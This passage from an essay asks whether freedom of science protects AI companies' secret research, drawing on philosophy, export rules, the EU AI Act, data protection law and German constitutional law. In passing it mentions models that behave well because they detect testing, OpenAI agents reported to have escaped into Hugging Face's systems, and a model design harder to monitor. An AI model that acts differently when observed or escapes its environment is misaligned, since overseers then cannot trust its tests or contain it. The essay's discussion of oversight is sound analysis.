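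By contrast, the claim that a model is safe is a prediction about what it will do in a huge number of situations, most of which nobody has tried. Suppose a company runs 1,000 independent trials and the model never misbehaves. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Even that calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use, which outsiders can't judge without seeing the trials.

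How the company made and tested the model also affects how much a good score means. The training data may have contained the test questions, or the model may have behaved well because it picked up on signs that someone was testing it. If the company tried five versions of the test and reported only the one the model passed, the result means less than it seems to. Readers can't learn any of this from the score. They can check a proof without knowing about the author's failed attempts, but failed attempts at a safety test are part of the evidence.

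Outsiders can sometimes refute a safety claim without knowing how the model was trained. If a company says that its model never gives instructions for making a weapon, a single answer containing them proves the company wrong. But outsiders can't confirm a claim like that, and they can't refute it either if the company hasn't released the model. People who fear a model are therefore least able to criticize it before its release, when they might still prevent the harm.

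A few safety claims resemble theorems. Engineers can prove that a small program never does certain things, and others can check the proof. Nobody can yet do this for the overall behaviour of a large language model, so the success of the mathematics release gives outsiders little reason to trust a company's safety tests.

The release also contained claims about the model, which outsiders can't check the way they can check the mathematics. OpenAI says that an internal model produced the results, and outsiders have only the company's word for how much help the model had and how often it failed. Someone worried about the model would most want to know these facts. A company can therefore be open about what its model has discovered and still tell people very little about whether they should be afraid of it.

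### Is secret research science?

In *To be Scientific is to be Communist* (2023), Liam Kofi Bright and Remco Heesen offer a more radical answer to the companies. They think secret research isn't properly science, so the freedom of science would presumably not apply to it. The title refers to one of the four norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton listed in 1942. This communist norm, which has nothing to do with party politics, requires scientists to share their findings and claim no private ownership of them.

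Bright and Heesen reach their view by rejecting a more obvious one, on which research is scientific if it succeeds in producing knowledge. That would rule out careful experiments that find nothing and mistaken theories, such as the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, even though both are science. It would also count looking around a room to see what colour the chairs are as science, since this is a very reliable way to gain knowledge.

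So they look for a social norm that scientists share across fields. In one survey they cite, more than 75% of scientists supported each of Merton's four norms, and in others support for the communist norm reached 95%. They propose that a claim is scientific if its author makes it suitably available to other scientists and doesn't use ownership to stop them from accessing, using or evaluating it. The more fully a claim meets this standard, the more scientific it is.

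The proposal handles some cases well. Alchemists kept their journals secret, a habit early modern scientists fought to overcome. Cranks publish eagerly but don't care about the replies, so they aren't really submitting their work for evaluation. The proposal also yields a sensible result for the 722 manuscripts. OpenAI's theorems are scientific claims because anyone may read, use and attack them, while its claims about the unreleased model are much less scientific.

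Scientists who withheld their work are a harder test for the argument. Henry Cavendish, who died in 1810, left unpublished experiments that anticipated Coulomb's law of electric force and Ohm's law of resistance. James Clerk Maxwell published them in 1879. It seems strange to say that the experiments became scientific only then, since nobody had changed what Cavendish wrote.

Bright and Heesen could accept this. For them, being scientific means taking part in a shared activity, and Cavendish hadn't yet taken part with those experiments. This is partly right, because Coulomb and Ohm got no help from him and had to find the laws themselves. Still, most people would say Cavendish was doing science and failed to share it. The Manhattan Project is a similar case. Its physicists shared findings with each other under military control, so on Bright and Heesen's view their work would presumably be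 scientific to some intermediate degree. But it's hard to believe their physics would have become better science if the army had let them publish it.

Delayed publication is less of a problem, because the view allows for degrees. A DeepMind paper held back for six months becomes available after that. Every scientist keeps results back for a while, if only to check them, so a sensible version of the norm has to allow some delay. How much it should allow depends on the effects of the delay, which are usually worse for a safety warning than for a theorem.

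The main problem with the definition is that a company need not accept it. Bright and Heesen acknowledge that they chose the norm because they wanted to criticise commercial research, and that they have no knockdown argument for it. If a critic tells a company that it has no freedom of research because secret work isn't science, the company can reasonably reply that the critic has only redefined the word. The critic would do better to give the reasons that led Bright and Heesen to the definition.

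Those reasons are about incentives and don't depend on what anyone calls science. Academics have a strong incentive to share their results widely. For a company, sharing is at best incidental to its goals, and it is often profitable to share only the favourable results, as when drug companies left unwelcome trials unpublished. Bright and Heesen also cite tobacco companies, which spread doubt about dangers they knew were real. They think such behaviour is often rational for a business, so it will continue as long as it is profitable.

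They admit that academics also manipulate data to get published, but think companies do it more often and with worse consequences. Most of their evidence comes from the drug, tobacco, food and fossil fuel industries, and an AI company might behave better. But outsiders can't assume that it does, because misconduct in those industries looked like ordinary research until someone obtained the documents.

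### Can commercial secrecy serve knowledge?

In 2013, the philosopher Jeroen de Ridder asked whether the effects of secrecy on knowledge could ever justify it. He distinguished several kinds of secrecy and judged them by a standard based on work by Kitcher and the philosopher Alvin Goldman. He accepted some kinds, particularly when the motive was a moral concern that applies to everyone. Secrecy that serves special interests, often commercial ones, did not meet his standard.

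This view draws finer distinctions than Bright and Heesen's, and it suits AI companies' mixed motives better. If a company withholds details that would help someone build a biological weapon, de Ridder's first category might cover it, while the second covers withholding the size of its training data so that rivals can't copy it. Companies often give both reasons at once, so someone has to determine which reason applies to each secret.

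A company will answer that some research would not be done without commercial secrecy, because investors might not spend billions on finding a training method that a rival could copy the next day. Bright and Heesen reply that a government could nationalise the research. That would change the incentives, but it would also give control of the research to a government that may want to keep it secret for military reasons. They give a better reply when they cite two law professors, Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg, who doubt whether ownership always encourages invention, since it can also stop others from building on what exists.

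The objection probably has some force for the most expensive training runs, though nobody knows how much. But even if it is entirely right, it only shows that secrecy can increase the amount of research. More research doesn't provide the criticism that is supposed to make research reliable. A company that relies on the objection is arguing that innovation justifies secrecy, and the public may accept that argument for some research but reject it for work that endangers people.

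Wilholt has also defended industrial research against its critics. His *Design Rules* (2006) examines the complaint that research aimed at immediate use produces less valuable knowledge than research driven by curiosity. His example is companies' work in the 1990s on giant magnetoresistance, a large change in the electrical resistance of thin magnetic layers when they enter a magnetic field. The companies wanted to use it to read hard disks. Wilholt came to a fairly optimistic view of what they learned, despite the pressure on them to produce something useful.

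This case is good evidence that a profit motive doesn't ruin research. It is weaker evidence for secret research, because much of the work was public. Academic groups had published the discovery of the effect in the late 1980s, and physicists at IBM described their own version of the device in a physics journal in 1991. A company can protect an invention with a patent and still let other physicists examine it. Who pays for research is therefore a separate question from whether anyone else can check it, though Bright and Heesen tend to treat the two as one.

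### Does the criticism have to be public?

In 1981, the British philosopher Michael Dummett held that research requires communication among scientists but not with the public. This seems to help the companies. If he is right, the publicity condition is too strong, and a company might meet its obligations by sharing its methods with other experts while telling the public nothing.

Another philosopher, Stephen John, is even less attached to openness. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he uses the example of climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be open, transparent or even sincere. His argument depends on the different ways non-experts learn from experts. The worry behind it may be that most people can't assess a climate model, so if scientists publish every doubt and discarded calculation, hostile readers may use them to mislead everyone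 else.

Dummett and John are a useful check on exaggerated claims for publicity. In the calculation above, readers who can't recognise the flaw add nothing, however many there are, so only experts matter for finding errors.

But AI companies don't meet Dummett's weaker requirement either, because he did not allow secrecy from other scientists. When companies cite competition as a reason for secrecy, they want to hide their work from scientists at other AI companies, who know most about how to train such models and would be among the best critics of the work. John's argument doesn't help them much, since a climate scientist who simplifies a finding for the public has normally let other climate scientists see the details.

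It is also hard to decide who the experts are. In 2026 a relevant critic of an AI system might be a computer scientist, a biologist who recognises a dangerous answer, or a nurse who has watched patients rely on a chatbot. A company that chooses its critics has to guess which of them will notice a problem, and Gundling's point about fallibility applies to that guess too. If the company publishes its research, critics it would never have thought to ask can come forward.

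## Do the arguments from democracy and personal autonomy cover a company's secret work?

In 1792 the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician, advised France's Legislative Assembly on how the new state should organise education and science. He wrote that no public power should be able to prevent "the development of new truths" or the teaching of theories that went against its policies or interests. He wanted bodies independent of the government to appoint professors and oversee textbooks, because he thought a republic could keep improving its laws only if people kept criticising them.

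Wilholt finds an early version of the argument from democracy in Condorcet. Voters have to judge what laws and policies would do, but they can rarely find this out themselves. In 1985 the political theorist Robert Dahl based a right to free inquiry on this need. In Wilholt's example, citizens can trust what toxicologists say about a substance only if politicians don't decide which substances are tested. Even if toxicologists can publish freely, a government that controls their choice of projects can block research that would produce an unwelcome result.

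Something like this may have happened in the United States. By 2006 NASA had halted the Deep Space Climate Observatory, an almost finished satellite meant to measure how much sunlight the earth reflects. NASA cited the cost. But the Bush administration had a record of suppressing evidence that people cause climate change, and Wilholt suspects that officials either gave in to political pressure or acted on a guess about what politicians wanted. The satellite was launched in 2015.

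### Findings that voters never see

The argument from democracy depends on publication more obviously than the epistemic defence does. Suppose a chemical company's toxicologists work without political pressure and discover that a common solvent causes cancer, but the company keeps their report secret. Their independence does not help the voters who have to decide whether to ban the solvent.

John Adams, later the second American president, wrote in 1765 that "liberty cannot be preserved without a general knowledge among the people". In the same passage, which the sociologist Weingart quotes in *Die Stellung der Wissenschaft im demokratischen Staat* (roughly, "the place of science in the democratic state"), Adams says that keeping the means of knowledge within reach of the lowest ranks matters more to the public than all the property of the rich. He wasn't thinking of company laboratories,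 but a company that withholds politically important findings because it owns them puts property ahead of public knowledge.

Journalists and independent experts can tell voters what the research found, so voters don't have to read it themselves. But those experts must be free to speak. If a company shows its findings to other scientists only after they promise to keep quiet, it may get good criticism, but voters still learn nothing.

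Weingart thinks the argument from democracy works only if democracy is understood as citizens forming their opinions by exchanging reasons. On the rival view, people start with fixed interests and bargain until they reach a compromise, so science has no special place. Wilholt doesn't think the argument depends so heavily on the first view, and he seems to be right, since a translator who wants only to protect her income still needs to know whether AI is likely to take her job before she can bargain sensibly.

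Wilholt also limits the argument to research that we can expect to matter for political decisions, which includes climate science but not the mapping of stars. Research on how AI affects wages, whether chatbots sway voters or how often agents escape their intended environments clearly qualifies. Most of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts probably don't. Wilholt admits that the line is hard to draw, because a project's political relevance may depend on details that are easy to miss. A cheaper way to train models looks like a technical matter, but it becomes politically relevant if it allows many more people to build dangerous ones.

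A company could use this vagueness to claim that most of its work is politically relevant. But the more its findings matter to voters, the more reason voters have to demand to see them.

The argument does give a company some protection. If a president ordered an AI company to abandon a study of job losses because the results might embarrass him, Condorcet's objection would apply, even if the company hadn't yet published anything. A safety audit is different, because the auditors don't tell researchers what to find. Officials could still use audits to punish a company for unwelcome findings, which is a good reason to choose auditors who don't answer to politicians rather than to abandon audits.

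It is also odd to invoke democracy to keep voters out of decisions about secret research. In the 1960s the American political scientist Don Price worried that organised science had become an "estate", a privileged group that received public money without democratic control. AI companies rely mostly on private money, but their work can affect people who never agreed to it. Democracy exists partly to let voters decide which risks to accept, and they can't do this well if the people who create the risks also control what voters know.

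### When the company is the power

Condorcet worried about governments. In Forschung & Lehre, Wilholt extends the worry to "similarly powerful actors" who could steer research towards certain results or suppress others. He thinks the argument supports a kind of separation of powers, in which those who hold political power don't also determine what scientists study.

A large AI company can't imprison anyone, but it can end a study without explanation, and it has data that nobody else can collect. If the argument applies to that kind of power, it protects the company's researchers from their employer. It would then support rules that let them publish politically important findings against the company's wishes.

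The dispute over OpenAI's economic research is a good test of these arguments. WIRED reported in late 2025 (*OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*) that the company had grown reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left that September after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there. He told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

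OpenAI denies that it pulled back. It says it hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. In the month Cunningham left, it also published a large study of how people use ChatGPT, which he co-wrote. WIRED relied on four anonymous sources, whose accounts are weaker evidence than a withheld manuscript would be. The reports therefore don't establish that OpenAI suppressed a particular finding.

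In defending the company, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, urged it to act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. That is reasonable to ask of a company that is changing the economy, and helping people who lose their jobs may well be better than only publishing papers about them. But a company that has to manage the consequences of its product also has a reason to influence what people believe about those consequences. Condorcet wanted to keep governments away from research for much the same reason.

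OpenAI had already lost one researcher, Miles Brundage, partly over limits on what he could publish. Brundage led a team that studied how ready the company and the world were for very advanced AI. When he left in October 2024, he said the limits had become too much, although he thought some were reasonable. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its staff, including its economic researchers, to other parts of the company.

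The evidence about Facebook is firmer because outsiders eventually saw the documents. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave journalists internal research in which Facebook's staff had concluded that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. This was a fair point about the statistics, but critics could weigh it only because Haugen had copied the slides. Parents and legislators had an obvious interest in the findings, but Facebook had decided not to share them.

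No government steered any of this research. If the accounts are right, the companies themselves kept politically relevant knowledge from voters, and a stronger freedom from outside interference would have made that easier.

A company can reply that it paid for these studies and might not run them if it had to publish embarrassing results. This is a serious objection to forced publication, since voters gain nothing from research that no one does. It's a much less persuasive argument for freedom of research, because the company would be asking for special protection on behalf of voters while keeping the right to withhold all the results from them.

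### Inquiry for its own sake

The argument from personal autonomy suits secret research much better. Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian statesman who later helped found Berlin's university, wrote in 1792 that the true purpose of human beings is to develop all their powers into a well-proportioned whole, and that freedom is the first condition of this. The philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte went further and claimed a human right to inquire without limit into every possible object of thought. He thought people need this freedom to be independent beings at all.

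Both arguments rest on the idea that we can't direct our own lives without knowledge. We need it to work out what we want and how to get it, so other people should not stop us from seeking knowledge. Wilholt notes that some people still regard this as the central argument for academic freedom, and cites a 1987 paper by the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

If any justification for open inquiry also covers secret research, it is probably the argument from personal autonomy, which does not depend on publication. Henry Cavendish left his electrical experiments unpublished, but he developed his powers as fully as he would have by publishing them. If somebody had burned down his laboratory because he never shared his results, they would have wronged him, even if the rest of us had lost nothing.

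Wilholt thinks the argument from personal autonomy has little force in present-day debates. One of his reasons is that science is now mostly a collective enterprise that depends on public money, and a right to seek knowledge unhindered isn't a right to state funding. This reason doesn't count against an AI company that pays for its own research.

His other reasons are more awkward for them. We have to weigh autonomy against other values, such as happiness, justice and solidarity, and it gives us a reason to leave people alone only while they respect other people's rights. Humboldt would have agreed. In his 1792 book on the limits of the state, he thought the state's proper task was to keep its citizens secure from one another and from foreign enemies. He would have objected to an official telling Cavendish what to think about electricity, but that doesn't mean he would have let Cavendish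 store gunpowder under his neighbours' houses.

Personal autonomy gives very strong protection to inquiry that has almost no effect on other people, such as reading, calculating and thinking. A large training run, by contrast, needs a data centre and may produce agents that reach other people's computers. Fichte defended a right to think about anything, but that right doesn't obviously extend to building whatever one has thought of. Even if it did, an inspection would usually leave the researchers as free to learn as they were before.

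The people who object to the research have a claim to autonomy too. A student choosing a career wants to know what AI will soon be able to do, and someone who runs a hospital's computers wants to know whether a new model can break into them. Respecting their autonomy doesn't normally require strangers to tell them these things. But a company that increases the dangers they face and hides the evidence makes it harder for them to protect themselves, and it can't then count only its own side's autonomy.

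### Can a company have autonomy?

Humboldt and Fichte were writing about people. A company doesn't have powers to develop into a well-proportioned whole, and it doesn't need knowledge to lead a life of its own. Wilholt says the argument covers individuals who use their own efforts to seek knowledge that matters for their own freedom. He answers the more tempting argument, that research deserves autonomy because its results make people freer, by pointing out that public roads also make people freer to move around and nobody demands freedom of road-building.

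The best reply is that a company consists of people who have pooled their inquiries. Suppose five friends rent a garage and study small language models together without telling anyone. Each of them was free to do this alone, and it would be strange if they lost that freedom by cooperating. Modern science needs teams and expensive equipment, so a freedom that covered only solitary thinkers would be almost worthless. On this view, the friends' freedom extends to a company as large as OpenAI.

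The reply is right about the friends, who choose their own questions and can take everything they have learned with them if they leave. In a company, managers choose the questions and employees promise to keep the answers secret. A researcher who resigns may be unable to use her most interesting discovery, so the company's secrecy restricts her inquiry.

The researcher agreed to the restriction, and the company pays her for it. She may have joined because no university could offer her the same questions and computers. If so, a government that shut the company down would take something valuable from her, and her autonomy is some reason against a ban. But her consent shows only that the company hasn't wronged her, not that its choice of questions is her own.

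Executives choose the research questions, so perhaps the freedom at stake is theirs. They may be as curious as any amateur working in a garage. But they largely want to protect their power to direct other people's research with investors' money and to decide who hears about it. They may have good grounds for wanting that power, including the property and contract rights that any business can rely on, but an individual's need for knowledge doesn't seem to justify it.

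German lawyers have faced a version of this problem with universities. According to Weingart, one of them, Eberhard Schmidt-Aßmann, argues that an organisation's freedom of science must always rest on the freedom of the people in it. In his view, an organisation gets protection of its own only once it forms its own will and achieves things that can't be described as the work of its separate members. If the organisation and an individual researcher come into conflict, the researcher's freedom comes first.

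A big AI company would easily pass the test of having its own will. But if we carry the idea over from universities, we also carry over the condition that the company could speak for its researchers against outsiders but would have no such claim against the researchers themselves.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI faced this kind of conflict in the autumn of 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The news became public on October 1. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work required. The researchers published a letter a week later. The company then defended its decision, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety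 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI gave few details about why it fired the three safety researchers. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company spoke of a pattern of misconduct by all three and didn't connect the dismissals with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI had some reason to worry about leaks, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

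The researchers give a different account of each case. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." He says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR.

Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch dangerous behaviour. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that he coordinated this work with executives and board members, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had permission to use the account for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed her access, although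 she had asked it to. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she reported it within minutes.

All three deny leaking to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor, and they say the resulting article damaged their own work. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

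Outsiders would find it hard to judge between these accounts. The researchers' version is more detailed, but they want to clear their names, and an employer may have decent reasons not to publish the details of a disciplinary case. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many people use them just for privacy. Both sides could also be partly right, because someone can break a rule about information while trying to make a model safer.

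Wang's case, as she describes it, has little bearing on freedom of research, since a university might also dismiss someone for reading a dean's email. The other two cases are more relevant because talking to outside scientists was part of the work.

If OpenAI is right about everything, it enforced confidentiality rules that its employees had accepted, as any company might. But it still decided whom its researchers could talk to and what they could say, which the friends in the garage decide for themselves. If the researchers are right, OpenAI also punished people for helping outsiders understand a dangerous failure. Either way, the company cannot describe its secrecy as the pooled freedom of the people it dismissed.

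The rest of the company's staff may not want it to use their freedom as an argument against limits either. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about the speed of AI development.

The three want to be able to raise safety concerns openly and work closely with outside organisations, under rules that make clear what will get someone dismissed. They aren't asking OpenAI to publish everything. They stress that they protected sensitive details, and they object to the leak to the press. They call the freedom they want "an essential safety mechanism", which makes their case sound closer to the argument from democracy than to Humboldt's, since they want it mainly for the sake of the people AI might harm.

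On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information. According to Constantin, they claim that two employees warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Casar had already written to OpenAI about the attack. The Democrats say the company's August 31 answer didn't mention the warnings, and they had to cite The New York Times for what the executives told the employees.

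## Does the law make protection of research depend on publication?

Some laws give research special treatment only if the researchers intend to publish it, while others protect research even if it is never made public. These laws also exempt researchers from different restrictions, and a rule about sending knowledge abroad may reasonably treat publication differently from a rule about running experiments.

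### American export rules

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union and its allies were getting military technology from American laboratories. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study found that a lot of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication.

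President Reagan set the policy three years later in NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). Under this directive, the products of "fundamental research" should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the research, and it should consider classification before awarding the money. Fundamental research means work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The directive distinguishes it from "proprietary research" and from industrial development, whose results are usually restricted for commercial or security reasons.

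The directive comes close to making protection depend on publication, but it has little to do with most AI companies because it covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories. A company that pays for its own training runs gets no protection from it, even if it publishes everything.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) limit the technology that people may send abroad, and often what they may share with a foreign colleague inside the United States. Under Section 734.8, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the products of fundamental research, including a company's, are "not subject to the EAR" as long as the researchers intend to publish them. Once a researcher or company decides to keep results "restricted or proprietary", the controls can apply to them as they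 do to other technology.

Research qualifies for the exception if it is meant for publication, "whether it is ever accepted by scientific journals or not", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The researchers must be free to publish, although a sponsor may check a paper for confidential information it gave them or delay it briefly to protect a patent. If Google DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers for six months to protect its lead over competitors, as the Financial Times reported, those results probably don't qualify during that time. They could qualify afterwards, because the exception applies again once all the restrictions have ended.

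A company that loses the exception can still do the research. It may need a licence to share the results with foreigners, though for much technology it doesn't. American export law therefore makes the freedom to share knowledge depend on publication, but doesn't restrict the choice of questions and methods.

The first of two plausible reasons for this condition is that science works better when it is open. In the directive, Reagan called the free exchange of ideas "a vital component" of the environment that American science needs. In its announcement, the White House mentioned a widespread fear that export controls "could restrain free and open exchange of fundamental scientific information" (Reagan Library, 1985).

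The other reason is practical: once a result appears in a journal, a Soviet engineer can read it in a library, so requiring a licence to post him a copy achieves nothing. This reason shows only that officials can't usefully control information already available to everyone, whereas the first supports a publicity condition because it treats openness as worth protecting.

### The rule on model weights

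In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended export controls to the weights of some AI models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models that have both military and civilian uses and whose owners keep the weights secret. The control had a threshold of 10^26 training operations and did not apply to models whose weights had been published.

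This looks like the rule on fundamental research, since publishing removes the need for a licence. But according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the bureau also exempted closed models above the threshold if they were less powerful than the best open ones, although their owners had published nothing. This was presumably because an adversary could already download something better. That practical reason explains both exemptions, while the value of openness explains only the one for published models.

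The exemption for published weights would also be a poor answer to the objection that a model is dangerous. If a model can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, publishing its weights gives the criminal a copy.

Companies were due to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of the bureau told officials not to enforce the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's auditing office, whether the press release counted as a rule. In February 2026 the bureau sent the White House a final rule rescinding parts of the old one, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws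 AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). By then the control on weights had been in the regulations for more than a year, and officials were still under instructions not to enforce it.

The Trump administration has since taken a similar approach to open models in its voluntary pre-release reviews of advanced AI. The reviews exempt open-weight models, but *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told AI executives in August that they might end the exemption. This suggests that officials don't see the exemption as a protection that open developers have earned by publishing.

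### Research before release in the EU

The European Union's AI Act exempts research without requiring publication. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they are placed on the market or put into service. A company can therefore train and test a model in secret before most of the Act's duties begin.

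In the preamble, the legislators cited respect for the freedom of science as one reason for protecting research. They also wanted to support innovation, which may better explain Article 2(8). Still, this is a clear example of inheritance in law, because the legislators appealed to the freedom of science and then gave the benefit to open and secret laboratories alike.

It is harder to say how far the exemptions cover a model that a company uses but never releases, such as one that a company in Paris trains and keeps for its own staff. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

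Article 2(8) covers the engineers' work while they train and test the model. Once other employees use it every day to write code for the company's products, the company has arguably put an AI system into service, so Article 2(8) no longer applies. Article 2(6) doesn't apply either, because writing code for products isn't solely scientific research. But if the staff use the model only to design and run experiments, the company has a decent claim to Article 2(6). This could include using AI to build more powerful AI, which worries many of the people who object.

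Losing the exemptions would often change little, because most of the Act's duties for AI systems depend on how the systems are used. The Paris company would have many duties if it used its model to rank job applicants, which would make it a "high-risk" system, but very few if it used the model to write code.

The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, including risk assessments for the most powerful ones, begin when a company places a model on the market. The preamble excludes a company's own model if it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A secret model would therefore probably count as on the market if it powered a public chatbot, but not if it only helped researchers. A model that a company uses only in California would also fall outside the definition of own use, which covers only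 use in the Union.

Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a limit that matters for safety. The legislators were concerned here with whether research affects other people, which is more closely connected to danger than whether it is published. But the limit works best when a company knows that its test has left the laboratory. It's doubtful that an accident like the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems would count as a real-world test.

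### What counts as scientific research in data protection law?

European data protection law also favours research. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, researchers may reuse personal data collected for another purpose and, in some cases, refuse a request to delete it. A company that trains AI models on personal data would gain a lot from counting as a scientific researcher.

The regulation doesn't define scientific research. Its preamble recommends a broad interpretation that includes "technological development and demonstration" and "privately funded research", and it sets no general duty to publish. In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors the EU's own institutions, proposed a narrower interpretation, in which research should aim to increase society's collective knowledge and wellbeing rather than mainly serve private interests. A company that keeps its training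 method secret to make money would struggle to meet that standard.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Research would have to add to existing knowledge or apply it in new ways, follow the ethical standards of its field, and aim at "the growth of society's general knowledge and wellbeing". The definition would still allow researchers to pursue a commercial interest.

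A company can publish its methods and still sell the product, so allowing a commercial aim doesn't mean allowing secrecy. The proposed definition mentions both wellbeing and knowledge. A company that publishes nothing could argue that its products increase wellbeing, but it is hard to see how a method that only one company knows could add to society's general knowledge. The company's best reply is that the definition concerns the aim of the research, so intending to publish one day might be enough. If regulators accepted that reply without checking what the company later published, the knowledge condition would be very weak.

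The Commission's text has no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, both adopt it, and they can rewrite the definition first. Until they adopt a definition, companies have to rely on an undefined term and a generous preamble.

### Freedom of science in the German constitution

Constitutional protection for secret research would matter more than statutory protection, because a constitutional right can override a statute. Weingart notes that the constitutions of Germany, Austria, Greece and Portugal protect freedom of science, as does the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, while Britain, France and the United States have no separate constitutional guarantee. Article 5(3) of Germany's Basic Law is especially strong because it gives legislators no general power to limit research.

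In 1973 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court defined research as intellectual activity that seeks new knowledge in a methodical, systematic and checkable ("nachprüfbar") way. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) cites this definition in *Einführung einer Veröffentlichungspflicht für Kooperationsverträge zwischen Hochschulen und Unternehmen* (2011), a paper on whether universities should have to publish their contracts with companies. The service adds that legal persons as well as individuals can claim freedom of research. That includes private institutes and, in principle, companies, though an American company would probably have to do the research through a subsidiary in Germany or elsewhere in the EU.

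Requiring research to be "checkable" is a weaker condition than requiring it to be public. A company that keeps careful records of an experiment has done something others could check, even if it never lets them do so.

German scholars disagree about whether the right covers unpublished research. According to Weingart, the legal scholar Hans-Heinrich Trute traces the freedom to resistance against church and state, when it meant a right to think freely and to express and teach one's findings. That history fits poorly with a company's claim to the right for research it wants to keep secret. Kleindiek (1998), in *Wissenschaft und Freiheit in der Risikogesellschaft* (roughly, "science and freedom in the risk society"), denies that Article 5(3) protects industrial research at all. He places companies and their scientists under Article 12, which protects the freedom to pursue an occupation.

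The law professor Klaus Ferdinand Gärditz thinks that Article 5(3) protects research whether or not anyone publishes it. In *Universitäre Industriekooperation, Informationszugang und Freiheit der Wissenschaft*, he examines a contract between the University of Mainz and a foundation that promised up to 100 million euros for a biology institute. He concludes that the university should never have accepted a clause requiring consent to the institute's publications, but he still thinks unpublished research is protected, even when the researchers hope to get rich. Academics also want promotions and higher salaries. If only disinterested people qualified, the right would favour those wealthy enough not to need the money.

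His main argument is that researchers often don't know until the end whether they have found anything worth publishing, and journals may reject it even if they have. Freedom to publish would also be worth little if the state could control how people reached their findings. Unpublished findings can still matter. For example, a drug researcher who discovers a serious risk may commit a crime by helping to market the drug, even if nobody else knows about the discovery.

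These are good reasons to protect research before publication, but they don't help someone who never intends to publish. Gärditz himself says the freedom doesn't cover scientific methods used purely inside a company, for instance to improve a product, if the work is never supposed to reach other scientists. He also thinks industrial researchers must have room to make their own scientific judgements and, where appropriate, to state them in public without their employer preventing it. He cites Gabriele Britz, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, for the related point that commissioned research counts only as far as independent work remains possible.

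Much secret AI research would probably fail these tests. If a company develops a training method for its next product and never intends to disclose it, the work looks like the internal use that Gärditz excludes. And if OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak because of how he communicated with METR, as he claims, the company would struggle to argue that its researchers were free to state their judgements.

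Gärditz also accepts that researchers may withhold findings because they doubt the results, want to wait for more data or fear that others will misuse the findings. He does not accept withholding them to protect sales or to publish at a more profitable time. He is writing mainly about research for which the state is responsible, so a private company could reply that it owes the public less. But if the freedom exists to protect scientific judgement, it is a weak basis for protecting decisions about sales, whether the laboratory is publicly or privately funded.

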